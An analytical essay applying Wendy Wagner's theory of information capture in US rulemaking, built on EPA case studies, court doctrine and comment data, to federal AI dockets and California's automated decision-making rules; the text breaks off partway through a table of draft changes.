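# Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture, applied to AI rulemaking

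## What information capture and filter failure mean, and how the law produces them

Information capture is a theory in American administrative law about how the volume and difficulty of information can decide who controls a regulation. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) developed it in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, drawing mainly on pollution rules, where companies know far more about their own plants than the officials who regulate them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have a similar advantage over the governments now writing rules for them. But the theory depends on some fairly specific features of US law, so it applies to AI only where those features, or similar ones, are present.

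Congress often passes a statute in general terms and leaves a federal agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), to write the binding details. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets out the usual procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposed rule. Anyone may then submit written data, views or arguments, which go into a public file called the docket. The agency must consider these comments before it issues the final rule with a statement of its reasons. People affected by the rule can then ask a federal court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

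### The two definitions

Wagner defines information capture as "the excessive use of information and related information costs" to gain control over a rule of this kind. She also describes it as the "inadvertent or the strategic use of costly communications" that go well beyond what the sender needs to get a message across. Information costs are the time, money and expertise people need to obtain and understand information. Repetition, side issues, specialist language and trivial detail all raise these costs, as do flimsy threats of litigation, which the other side still has to investigate.

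Information capture can happen without anyone intending it, and agencies can do it as well as industry, so the common summary of the theory, that industry buries the regulator in paper, is too narrow. A company whose lawyers file everything that might help in court can end up controlling a rule without planning to exhaust anyone. An agency can capture the process with a proposal so long and technical that outsiders give up on it, and Wagner allows that an agency and an outside party can do this to each other in the same rulemaking. Money helps but does not decide the outcome. A poorly funded group can succeed when the public cares about the issue and the group has enough at stake, or when it holds information that makes taking part easier. A party can win by wearing the others down until they stop contesting points, without persuading them.

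Wagner attributes information capture to filter failure, by which she means that administrative law does not make participants select and condense their material for the people who must read it. She credits the phrase to Clay Shirky, who writes about the internet and gave a talk in September 2008 entitled "It's Not Information Overload. It's Filter Failure". Long before that, Herbert Simon, the Nobel Prize-winning student of organisations, had argued that attention is the scarce resource in a large organisation and that most information systems do nothing to conserve it. Attention is clearly scarce in an agency with a fixed staff and a statutory deadline.

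Courts, by contrast, routinely filter what they receive. Appeal judges cap the length of briefs and sometimes set their margins and font size, and trial judges can exclude relevant evidence that would waste the jury's time. Lawyers therefore have to sort their material before a judge sees it. Rulemaking has no page limit, and the agency does the sorting at its own expense. The kind of filter Wagner has in mind would make commenters condense what they send without turning anyone away, because she does not blame the problem on letting everyone comment.

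These definitions are imprecise because "excessive" implies a right amount of information, which Wagner does not specify. She concedes that the threshold would be hard to set and easy to dispute, and leaves it to experiment, arguing that a system with almost no filters needs at least some. That is good enough for an argument about how Congress and the courts designed the procedure. It is less helpful for judging whether capture has occurred in a single docket of ten thousand pages, since a hard subject may need that many.

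### How it differs from other kinds of capture

Older accounts of capture are mostly about what officials and politicians want. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, lists the usual causes: officials who hope for a job in the industry, legislators who deprive an agency of funds, and presidents who appoint administrators hostile to the agency's mission. Engstrom, in *Corralling Capture*, distinguishes the classic kind of capture from a newer "cognitive" or "cultural" kind, in which an industry persuades regulators to think as it does. Wagner's information capture can occur even when officials are incorruptible and unconvinced, because they may still concede a point when they have no time to fight it or when only one side is threatening to sue.

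Shapiro also uses the phrase "information capture", but more loosely. He argues that industry supplies most of what an agency hears, and that officials drift towards its view because people give too much weight to whatever comes most readily to mind. This is close to cultural capture. He treats filter failure only as something that makes the drift worse. Anyone gathering evidence for "information capture" therefore has to check whether an author means Wagner's sense or Shapiro's.

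Millions of people who would each gain a little from cleaner air seldom organise, whereas a dozen refiners readily do. Wagner accepts this and adds a separate problem, which affects groups that have already organised. Each new technical issue makes it more expensive to stay in a rulemaking. It also lowers the return, because a nonprofit has trouble explaining the issue to its donors. A group may therefore leave halfway through, even after overcoming every obstacle to forming.

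Information capture involves more than one side knowing more than the other. A company can know more than an agency and disclose all of it, but at such length that the disclosure is useless. Wagner compares the cost of following a rulemaking for the best-informed participant with the cost for the worst-informed, a gap that an average across all participants would hide. She also counts secrecy as an information cost, since outsiders can obtain a withheld document only at great expense, if at all. This breadth makes the concept somewhat awkward to apply, because more disclosure is the obvious remedy for secrecy but may worsen an excess of information.

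### How the law rewards overload

The APA requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, and does not limit their number, length or technicality. Over the years, judges came to require agencies to answer comments as well. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), a federal appeals court threw out a Food and Drug Administration rule on whitefish, partly because the agency had not answered an important technical comment. The APA does not explicitly require agencies to respond to comments, as a post at the Yale Journal on Regulation points out; the duty comes mostly from lower-court decisions. It covers only "significant" comments, but staff have to guess which ones those are, and a judge may decide the question years later.

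Congress wrote one filter into the APA. The agency must give a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose, which was meant to let the public see what the agency had decided and why. Courts no longer require the statement to be concise. They send rules back when the statement lacks detail, but Wagner found no case in which a court rejected a statement for being too long or too hard to follow. Richard Pierce, who wrote a standard treatise on administrative law, writes that judges have in effect replaced "concise" and "general" with "detailed" and "encyclopedic".

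The strongest pressure on agencies comes from hard look review, in which a court examines closely whether the agency weighed the evidence and responded to significant comments. Judges developed it in the early 1970s, partly because they feared that agencies had come under the influence of the industries they regulated. The best-known version of the test comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which requires an agency to examine the relevant data, explain its choice satisfactorily and not overlook an important aspect of the problem. A complex rule can fail this test in more ways than a simple one.

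Wagner acknowledges that hard look review is the exception in practice and that most courts defer to EPA on technical rules. She argues that agencies still prepare for strict judges because they cannot know in advance which judges they will draw. They therefore support every assumption with literature and answer every credible-sounding point, however marginal. She adds that a huge record can also help an agency by exhausting its opponents, and perhaps the judges.

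The key doctrine for commenters is issue exhaustion, under which a party that did not raise an objection with the agency usually cannot raise it later in court. The courts meant this to spare agencies from premature lawsuits and late surprises, but it also leads careful lawyers to raise every plausible objection. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the appeals court in Washington held that a commenter cannot merely assert that the agency made a mistake but must explain the mistake and supply evidence. Another appeals court, in *Adams v. EPA* (1994), faulted EPA for ignoring comments the agency had thought too vague. So commenters have reason to submit a lot of detail, and agencies have reason to answer even comments that seem vague.

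The result is the kind of record that the Washington court called "a sump in which the parties have deposited a sundry mass of materials" in a 1979 case with a record of more than ten thousand pages.

Another doctrine, that a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, moves much of the real bargaining out of the docket. If the agency changes too much in response to comments, it has to publish a new proposal and take comments again. The safest course is therefore to nearly finish the rule before the public sees it, which means talking early to the parties who know most and are most likely to sue. Before the proposal is published, the agency mostly doesn't have to record its contacts. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of EPA, compared the formal comment period that follows to Japanese Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere. People who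 missed the early talks then face a dense proposal, parts of which make sense only to those who took part.

A company can resume bargaining with the agency after the final rule by suing and negotiating a settlement. The political scientist Cary Coglianese interviewed participants in hazardous waste rulemakings who described such suits as a way to reopen negotiations with fewer parties. The agency cannot change the text of a rule without another comment period, but it can offer an official interpretation or a promise about enforcement.

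Each party acts sensibly, but none bears the expense of the reading it makes the others do. Suppose a company can draft an argument for $5,000, and the argument has a one in a hundred chance of undoing a rule that would cost the company $10 million. The argument is worth $100,000 to the company, so the company files it. The agency may then spend $20,000 on a reply, and a small environmental group may spend a month's budget finding out whether the argument is any good, but the company counts neither expense. The agency weighs some staff time against the loss of a rule that took years to write, and it answers at length. Even an environmental group that sues to enforce a statutory deadline, as it has every reason to do, can make things worse, because an agency short of time may concede technical points just to get the rule out.

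### The conditions the theory needs

Wagner does not set out her conditions as a list, but her argument depends on six.

- **An unlimited record.** If the agency could cap submissions or return undigested ones, filing more would soon stop paying.
- **A duty to answer.** Officials who may read a submission and put it aside lose little from its length.
- **A credible threat of suit.** This is what gives a comment its force. In a case study of workplace safety rules that Wagner cites, the agency discounted or ignored the concerns of parties that had not preserved their right to go to court.
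- **Technical subject matter**, so that reading the record takes expertise as well as patience.
- **Low public visibility.** Press attention brings in donors, legislators and rival experts. Wagner adds that complexity can itself push a rule out of sight, so this condition partly depends on the one before.
- **Unequal resources**, or at least unequal access to the relevant information. Two well-matched sides have reason to expose each other's padding, which does some of the agency's filtering for it.

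The law creates the record, the duty and the threat. The other conditions vary from rule to rule. Wagner's main example, a rule on leaks from chemical storage tanks, comes close to meeting them all.

Engstrom draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same procedures. He thinks rulemaking is better insulated from capture than individual adjudications or enforcement decisions, because the APA makes agencies work partly in the open and lets interest groups alert Congress. The two views can be reconciled, because this safeguard works only when some group has the resources to follow the rulemaking. Engstrom is probably right about prominent rules with organised opponents, but publishing the docket gives little protection when a rule is so obscure that only the regulated companies can follow it.

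### Rulings since 2010

The Supreme Court has since made it riskier for an agency to leave a comment unanswered, which on balance strengthens the incentive to overload agencies with information. The main case is *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), in which the Court voted 5–4 to suspend an EPA plan to cut ozone pollution that drifts across state lines. EPA had designed the plan for 23 states. Lower courts then blocked EPA's rejection of 12 of those states' own plans, which removed those states, and over 70 percent of the emissions EPA had meant to address, from the federal plan. Some of the remaining states and several industry groups argued that EPA had never explained why its limits still made sense for fewer states.

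EPA replied that no commenter had raised this with "reasonable specificity", as the Clean Air Act requires. The majority disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that commenters need only put the agency on notice of an objection "in substance, if not in form". Some had warned that EPA would need a new assessment if it treated the states differently. EPA had added a clause to keep the plan in force if states dropped out, but the majority held that the clause did not answer the concern.

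Justice Barrett's dissent could almost serve as a case study for Wagner. The closest comment Barrett could find was one sentence in thousands of pages, and she read it as a different complaint, that EPA had proposed a federal plan before it finished rejecting the state plans. EPA had answered that complaint, and its response to comments ran to nearly 1,100 pages. Barrett would also have applied a Clean Air Act provision under which a procedural error counts only if the rule would probably have come out significantly different without it. A strict reading of that provision would do much to reassure agency lawyers, since a missed comment would no longer put a sound rule at risk.

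The majority's approach has the reverse effect. Staff must now answer both what a commenter wrote and what a court might later take it to mean. The effect on commenters is more mixed, because a short remark may now preserve a claim that once needed pages of support. That could shorten individual submissions, but it also makes it easier to raise many issues. The law firm Sidley, in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, advised challenging the agency's factual assumptions during the comment period, since a poor answer "can nullify the whole rule". Cooley PubCo (2024) compares the ozone case with *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC*, in which a court struck down a securities rule on share repurchases partly because the agency had failed to respond to comments. Still, the ozone ruling was a temporary order under one statute, and the majority said that EPA did not have to address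 every possible combination of states.

A day later the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision affects information capture less directly. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin (2024), in *After Chevron*, warn against overstating the change, because *Chevron* covered only interpretations of ambiguous law. The opinion, in a passage that appears in Tax Notes' *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron*, leaves review of policymaking and fact-finding deferential, so the reasons for building a large factual record remain. But the threat of a lawsuit is probably stronger. A company now has a better chance of winning on a point of law, and an agency that expects to lose on that point has more reason to bargain over the rest.

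The Supreme Court made the one clear move in the other direction in 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, it ruled 8–0 that a lower court had given too little deference to a federal board's review of a planned railway in Utah. The case concerned environmental impact statements, the studies that agencies must prepare before approving major projects. The Court told judges not to "micromanage" an agency's choices about the length and level of detail of such a study, in a passage quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that Justice Kavanaugh also urged agencies to stop producing voluminous statements. Wagner found much the same attitude missing from the case law on the concise general statement. But an impact statement is not a notice-and-comment rule, so an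 agency that took the advice and shortened its replies to comments would still have to worry about the ozone case.

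## Evidence from environmental rules, objections and Wagner's remedies

### The storage tank rule

In the mid-1990s EPA regulated the toxic vapour that escapes from chemical storage tanks at large petrochemical plants. The main requirement was that most tanks have a lid with a tight seal. Seals wear out, so EPA also had to decide how companies would find leaks. It required a company employee to look at the seal once a year, though it could have required monitors at the rim of each tank or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that finds a leak has 45 days to fix it and can give itself two extensions of 30 days each. Companies keep the inspection records on site and do not file them with EPA or the state.

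Wagner uses this rule to show how lenient terms can get through a process meant to be adversarial. EPA met industry groups at least three times about the tanks before it published its proposal, which also covered three other subjects and was over 187 pages long. Then 22 companies and trade associations commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. EPA answered more than a hundred contested issues across the four-part rule, and the final text and explanation filled 223 pages. Eighteen days later it reopened comment on one issue and received another 60 submissions. Industry then petitioned EPA to reconsider the whole rule, and EPA did not finish revising it until the end of 1996.

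In the final rule, EPA did not explain why one inspection a year was enough or indicate that anyone had objected. Wagner "surmises" that the public interest groups and state bodies could not keep up with so many disputes, and that EPA staff, working to a deadline, were cautious wherever industry might claim to know better. She adds that EPA may have conceded on inspections to win industry's support on something else. She cites no interviews or internal memos, so although the outcome looks lenient, the idea that overload caused it is a guess. The environmental groups may instead have read the provision and decided that the seals mattered much more than the inspections.

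### Who takes part, and who gets changes

Systematic studies are better evidence than a single rule. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) followed EPA's air toxics standards from the first recorded contacts to the disputes after publication. They coded the docket indexes and the changes that EPA listed as significant. They expected industry to dominate every stage and the changes between the proposed and final rules to favour it.

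Wagner had published preliminary figures from this project a year earlier. In the pre-proposal stage, EPA recorded an average of 153 contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. These averages, which appear in a footnote, do not match her main text, which says that industry had more than 700 times as many contacts as public interest groups and more than 50 times as many as state regulators. The averages give ratios of about 220 and 17. These smaller ratios are safer to quote and still very large, but they cover only the contacts that EPA chose to record, so the real imbalance could be larger or smaller.

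The imbalance continued in the comment period. Industry commented on every rule and filed over 76 percent of the comments. Public interest representatives, which here include state and local regulators, commented on fewer than half of the rules and filed an average of 5 percent of the comments. Commenters raised an average of 27 significant issues per rule, and 121 in the most contested one. EPA then made an average of more than ten changes that weakened a rule and two that strengthened it.

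Coglianese found much the same pattern in his hazardous waste study, which Wagner draws on heavily. He looked at the significant rules that EPA issued from 1988 to 1991 and interviewed more than forty officials and participants. Businesses took part in 96 percent of the rules and national environmental groups in 44 percent. Of 1,607 participants, nearly 60 percent came from industry and 4 percent from the environmental side. One corporate official described spending nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with a preamble, and giving it to EPA before the agency had really started its own. On a wood preserving rule, 267 individuals and groups commented, but only three groups went to court. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had been very active earlier but stayed out of the lawsuit, which undercut positions they had already won.

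The political scientists Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee looked beyond EPA to 40 little-noticed rules from four agencies. Business interests filed 57 percent of the comments and other nongovernmental organisations 22 percent, with public interest groups making up only a small part. When the Yackees compared the comments with the changes in the final rules, they found that business commenters had influence and others did not. But they did not measure how technical the rules were, and business could dominate an obscure rule that is easy to read because nobody else cares about it.

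None of these studies measured information costs directly. A proper test would compare rules with similar stakes and press coverage but records of very different lengths, to see whether public interest groups drop out of the rulemakings with longer records.

### Objections to the theory

The legal scholar Steven Croley argues in *Regulation and Public Interests* (2008) that rulemaking procedures protect agencies against biased information. Many groups can supply facts and question each other's, and the agency can do its own research, so a self-serving claim should not last long. Wagner accepts that this happened in the rules Croley studied. But public interest groups had initiated those rules and paid attention from the start, and she does not expect information capture in rules of that kind. She replies that in obscure rules, a right to rebut does little for a group that lacks the resources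 to find out what needs rebutting. Coglianese's figures support her to a degree, since no national environmental group took part in more than half of the hazardous waste rules. State regulators may sometimes have taken such groups' place.

Croley also emphasizes civic-minded staff, and Wagner agrees that they may be an extremely important counterweight. She expects less from the White House office that reviews major rules, citing Croley's own research, which found that 56 percent of the office's meetings about rules were with industry alone and 10 percent were with public interest groups alone.

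Howard Learner, who runs an environmental law organisation in the American Midwest, accepts most of Wagner's diagnosis in *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2011) but thinks she underrates good advocates. In his experience, a poor group can press the few points that will decide the matter, rather than answer everything, and find richer allies. For instance, makers of pollution-control equipment have joined environmental groups in asking for stricter mercury limits on coal plants, because such limits increase demand for their equipment. His objection is fair where a rule depends on one or two big questions. But this strategy would not have helped much with the storage tanks, because a group that concentrates on the big questions is likely to skip the inspection schedule.

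Wagner concedes that nobody can determine how much of these outcomes is due to information capture and how much to underfunded, demoralised agencies or White House interference. She argues that all these forces push in roughly the same direction, so capture probably accounts for some of the result. That is plausible, but the other forces could have produced much the same figures without capture.

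Industry's comments may also be right. Wagner reprints part of EPA's explanation of a rule on acrylic fibres to show how unreadable these documents are. Companies had told EPA that a steam treatment used in one manufacturing process would not work in another, because the second process never produces a solid that steam can clean without contaminating it. EPA agreed. A researcher counting changes would probably record this as a concession to industry, though the companies may have been right about the chemistry. The count also depends on how strict EPA's initial proposal is. Wagner and colleagues raise the possibility that EPA, expecting pressure, opens with an unusually strict one. If so, ten changes that weaken the proposal might only bring the rule back to what the agency originally wanted.

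The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that a policy can suit an industry without being captured, because the industry's interest and the public's sometimes coincide. To show capture, he asks for an account of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and evidence that the industry's efforts caused the move. Wagner doesn't need to show intent, since her kind of capture can be inadvertent, but she still needs to meet the other requirements. The air toxics figures show which way the rules moved, but not where they should have ended up. This gap is partly excusable, because EPA seldom estimates how many illnesses a stricter or looser version of a standard would prevent, so nobody has much to measure the final rule against.

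### Newer evidence on influence

In more recent studies with much larger samples, comments appear to have a weaker and more uneven influence than Wagner's early figures suggest. Love, in *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), tracked changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Fan and Yao's summary in *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no responsive change to that text. This pattern could arise if agencies write their replies mainly for a future judge, or if they read every comment carefully and find most of them unpersuasive.

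*When Will They Listen?*, which covers rules with large economic effects, reports that agencies changed something on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer wording, but significantly less often when the comment was about substance. Agencies wrote their most detailed replies to comments on a rule's legal foundation, yet rarely changed policy because of them. This last finding fits Wagner's theory well, because it suggests that agencies do much of this writing to defend the rule in court.

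A company can prepare for litigation without threatening it, because issue exhaustion only requires it to raise its objection, not to mention a lawsuit. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organised interests filed massive comments that seemed designed to build a record for litigation, while individuals mostly joined mass campaigns that told the agency little. Libgober and Rashin read and coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. Some individuals also offer expertise. *DOCKET* (2026), a collection of comments for testing AI tools, classes nearly one in ten individual comments as technical, although it finds individuals' arguments more scattered than organisations'.

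Fan and Yao have the most detailed data on EPA. They divided its rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations they addressed. Of 12,243 proposed obligations, only 684 drew any comment that the model could match. EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed and 51.5 percent of the others, but within a single rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to rely on. EPA made most of its revisions to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

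Fan and Yao also found that, among heavily discussed obligations, organisations supplied most of the commenters for 87 percent of those that EPA only reworded, against 57 percent of those it changed in substance. This is weak evidence against capture by organised interests. The reworded group contains just 15 obligations, Fan and Yao inferred from comment titles which commenters were organisations, and the category would put an oil company together with an environmental charity. The researchers conclude that the inequality arises mostly before the agency responds, in who is able to find and contest an obligation, but they do not claim to have disproved capture.

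That conclusion is close to Wagner's. The 11,559 obligations without a matched comment are what one would expect if rules were too dense to follow, but also if most obligations were uncontroversial. The data are also hard to use as a test of her theory because they omit most of the long technical filings she worries about and all the conversations before the proposal. In the full collection of EPA comments, 57 percent consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit their work, but attachments make up about 2 percent of the sample that Fan and Yao analysed.

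### Wagner's remedies

Wagner offers her remedies as ideas to try out. The most ambitious would change how courts review rules. Judges would first ask who had taken part in the rulemaking. If a broad mix of groups had been active throughout, the court would defer to the agency. If one side had dominated and then sued for more, the court would defer even further. But if the challenger had a strong interest in the rule and too little money or expertise to take part fully, the court would give the rule a hard look. The agency would then have a reason to seek out weak participants, and even a dominant company might want its opponents present, since a one-sided record would hurt its chances in court.

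Judges would need a measure of imbalance, and Wagner mentions ratios of four, ten or twenty-five to one. Groups could try to game any such threshold. A group that files nothing normally loses its right to sue, so a company might try to drive its opponents out altogether. Wagner would address this by letting some absent groups sue. A group could also hold back on purpose to earn the stricter review later, so she would make challengers show good faith. She would also have agencies record every contact, so that companies could not just move their lobbying to the pre-proposal stage. Even then, courts review few of the rules in question. Wagner's *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* found that they had reviewed only 8 percent of 90 air toxics rules. Learner adds that the change would take many years, whether it came through Congress or the courts.

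An agency could also appoint an advocate to file comments for people whom nobody else represents, or ask an expert committee to check whether the agency had neglected them. For the most important cases, Wagner suggests a hearing before an administrative judge whose decision would bind the agency. Hearings are slow and expensive, and it is hard to tell whether an appointed advocate is doing a good job. An agency can also ignore an expert committee, as EPA did when it rejected advice on soot limits that 20 of the committee's 22 members supported. Still, Learner points out that Michigan and Wisconsin have long paid for consumer and environmental groups to take part in hearings on utility prices, and that several other states have a permanent consumer advocate.

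The government could also pay groups to comment on obscure rules, or award a prize for the best comment on behalf of the public. An interest group could then sue if the agency ignored the winning comment, and recover its legal fees if it largely succeeded. Wagner warns that subsidies must be limited to obscure rules, because groups would otherwise spend the money on prominent rules they would have commented on anyway. She later became more pessimistic, and *The Administrative Process from the Bottom Up* (Komesar and Wagner, 2017) argues that simply giving money to poor groups will not solve the problem, because participants with more at stake can keep making it more expensive to take part.

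Limits on filings address filter failure most directly. Wagner would cap the length of comments, make commenters vouch for their data, and have courts send back rules that an environmental lawyer could not follow after a few hours' reading. One of Coglianese's interviews suggests that caps can work. A trade association's comments and EPA's proposals had filled about a foot and a half of shelf, but the appeal court's page limit restricted the association to 100 pages. Its representative admitted that on some of the abandoned issues "we were just whining". People could still write densely under a cap, and a company could get round a limit on meetings by sending its subsidiaries and trade associations. Courts would also have to relax issue exhaustion for points that a commenter had no room to make.

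Wagner's fifth idea, "policy in the raw", would give the agency some time to think before anyone lobbied it. A small team of officials would work from the statute alone, without hearing from interest groups, agency lawyers or political appointees. Outside experts would review its draft, and the agency would publish it. The agency could depart from the draft later but would have to explain any major change, and a court could review the explanation. Outsiders could then compare the final rule with a readable draft. Learner calls the plan "unwise and impractical", doubts that neutral experts exist, and thinks it would probably break open-government laws. Writing rules without industry's help would also be difficult in practice. One official told Coglianese that rules EPA wrote that way, from textbooks, would be "ridiculous". Wagner does allow the team to ask for specific facts, but each request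 would make the agency slightly more dependent on industry again.

The last remedy relies on competition between companies. The maker of a safer product could petition EPA to restrict a more dangerous competing product, and the two companies would argue the facts at a hearing. The outcome could range from a warning label to a ban. A company with cleaner technology could likewise ask for tighter pollution limits on its whole industry. Competitors know where to look in a huge record and have a commercial reason to do it. They also have a reason to exaggerate, which Wagner trusts the other side to expose. The remedy depends on companies differing enough to want to challenge each other, so she would let public interest groups bring petitions when companies will not.

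Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that lawyers too readily assume that more procedure will make agencies fairer or harder to capture. He says it can make both problems worse by giving well-funded opponents more ways to delay or block a rule. Several of Wagner's proposals are open to this criticism. The special hearing, the appointed advocate's filings and the duty to explain departures from the early draft would all give litigants something new to attack. Page limits and greater deference would instead reduce the agency's work. By 2017 Komesar and Wagner had concluded that judicial review of agencies should be either abolished or refocused on correcting the dominance of concentrated interests. Abolition would remove the threat of a lawsuit that makes overloading an agency worthwhile. Public interest groups would also lose that threat, and they often have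 little else to use against an agency that ignores them.

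## Does information capture occur in AI comment dockets?

The most direct evidence comes from citations. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) examined who supplies regulators with evidence, and of what kind, in 40 federal AI dockets from ten agencies. Company comments had fewer citations than comments of the same length from any other group except individuals. If companies gained control of rules by loading the record with technical material, their comments should contain a lot of it.

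### What companies cite

The dockets drew 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed duplicates, form letters, unreadable files and supplementary attachments. That left 2,664. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers sorted them into websites, research articles, government documents and legal sources. They then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would supply in comments of equal length, adjusting for organisations that comment repeatedly and for differences between dockets.

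A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The table shows the other groups' citations as multiples of that number. An asterisk marks a difference from business that could be due to chance.

| Commenter | All citations | Research | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
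| Government | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade association | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

The last three columns come from the paper's chart. The paper's text gives slightly different ratios, such as 7.84 for university research, and the underlying model lists 26 dockets instead of 40. The differences between groups are much larger than these discrepancies.

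Trade associations cited research about as often as companies did, but they cited law more than three times as often. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms rely on informal sources and leave the legal argument to their associations. Legal arguments are the ones that lay the groundwork for a lawsuit, so looking at companies alone understates what industry puts on the record. But the associations did not cite more than universities or civil society groups, and merging them with companies would not reverse the result.

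Companies did not cite their own work more than other commenters did, although the researchers had expected them to because an earlier study of food industry submissions found that pattern. Just over half of all commenters cited themselves at least once, and 38 of the 779 made 54.8 percent of the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 companies, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. One sentence in the paper's discussion says that business commenters referred to their own research most often, but this contradicts the paper's figures. Companies' own work made up 15.6 percent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 percent for universities.

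When companies cited their own research, 64.1 percent of the citations were to preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, compared with 38.5 percent when universities cited theirs. This result is exploratory and rests on only 117 company self-citations. Across all research citations, the preprint share was 41.9 percent, with no reliable difference between types of commenter. AI researchers routinely publish preprints, so a preprint is often just the current version of the evidence. But an official who receives an unreviewed paper from the company it concerns has to do the reviewing, which is an information cost.

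Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They think the risk comes from the few organisations that keep introducing their own evidence, not from industry as a sector.

This finding seriously weakens the popular version of Wagner's theory, in which industry supplies more technical documentation than everyone else. It does much less to weaken her actual argument, which is about the effort of reading. Holding length constant makes sense for comparing how people write, but length is one of the main ways to overload a reader. The study estimates that doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a university would match its number of citations. The paper does not report which groups write the longest comments.

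Citations are also a poor measure of how hard a comment is to deal with, because a good footnote makes a claim easier to check. The hardest statement to check in the docket may be an unsupported one about how a company's own model behaves, since nobody outside the company can test it. The study would also count a link to a developer's safety report as a website, along with news stories and blog posts.

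Only 165 of the submissions had more than one attachment, so the missing attachments matter less than they might seem to. Such material filled the huge records that judges complained about in the 1970s, and if companies were overwhelming agencies with it now, more submissions should have several attachments. The study does not cover private contacts before a proposal, and it could not measure influence on final rules because many of the dockets have not led to one.

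### Requests for information

A simpler explanation for why companies cite so little may be that many AI dockets are requests for information (RFIs), in which an agency asks for views without proposing a binding rule. In September 2025, for example, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public to identify federal laws, regulations and procedures that "unnecessarily hinder" AI. It sorted the possible barriers into five categories, including rules that assume a human operator and rules whose application to AI is unclear.

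Two replies show how differently groups can treat such a request. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, the privacy group EPIC objected that the office had asked only which laws hold AI back, not which new ones people need, and called on the office to withdraw the request. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) answered it in 23 pages in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They point out, for example, that pilots must hold a medical certificate, which makes no sense for software, and that the approval process for medical devices suits fixed products better than algorithms that keep learning. The submission has 19 footnotes by the eighth page, several citing the center's own earlier comments.

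In a notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency would have to answer the significant points in both replies or risk losing in court. Here the office could leave both unanswered because it had proposed no rule that a court could strike down. For the same reason, nobody lost a legal claim by staying silent. A longer submission might persuade someone, but it could not require the office to respond.

An RFI therefore lacks two of the conditions of Wagner's theory, a duty to answer comments and a credible threat of a lawsuit. Companies have little reason to build an elaborate record in response to an RFI, so their light citation is roughly what the theory would predict. The 40 dockets mix RFIs with proposed rules, so an average across all of them is a weak test of what happens when a lawsuit is possible.

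Companies can still gain a good deal from a request for information (RFI), since it helps an agency decide what to propose later. But the White House office narrowed the discussion through the question it chose to ask, before anyone had replied. That is closer to Shapiro's looser idea of capture than to Wagner's, since Shapiro includes cases where officials gradually adopt the views they hear most often. The replies are at least public, unlike most contacts with an agency before it proposes a rule.

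The two replies also show a problem with the phrase "honest brokers". Tran and colleagues take it from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who means experts who widen policymakers' choices. They apply it to civil society groups because those groups cite every kind of source. The privacy group and the law and economics center would probably both count as civil society groups, but they want opposite things, and the center takes money from companies, including some that disagree with it. A group can cite research, statutes and news stories all to push one policy.

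### California's rules on automated decisions

California offers a better test because its Privacy Protection Agency made binding rules, had to answer objections and expected a lawsuit. The rules cover automated decision-making, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, rank them among the most significant yet under the state's privacy law. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* lists the changes between drafts and gives a reason for each.

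The agency published its proposal in November 2024. In its comments, CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, argued that the draft exceeded the agency's authority and conflicted with existing law. Written comments ran to more than 1,664 pages, according to *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules* reports that business groups and legislators then pressed the agency to scale back the draft, while nearly 30 unions, privacy groups and digital rights groups urged it in April 2025 to proceed. About a week later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the agency to support cutting back the rules. The board then voted unanimously for a much narrower draft.

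| Subject | First draft | Final rule | Agency's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | Tools that replace or "substantially facilitate" human decisions | Tools that decide without human involvement | Commenters wanted a narrower definition, closer to other jurisdictions' |
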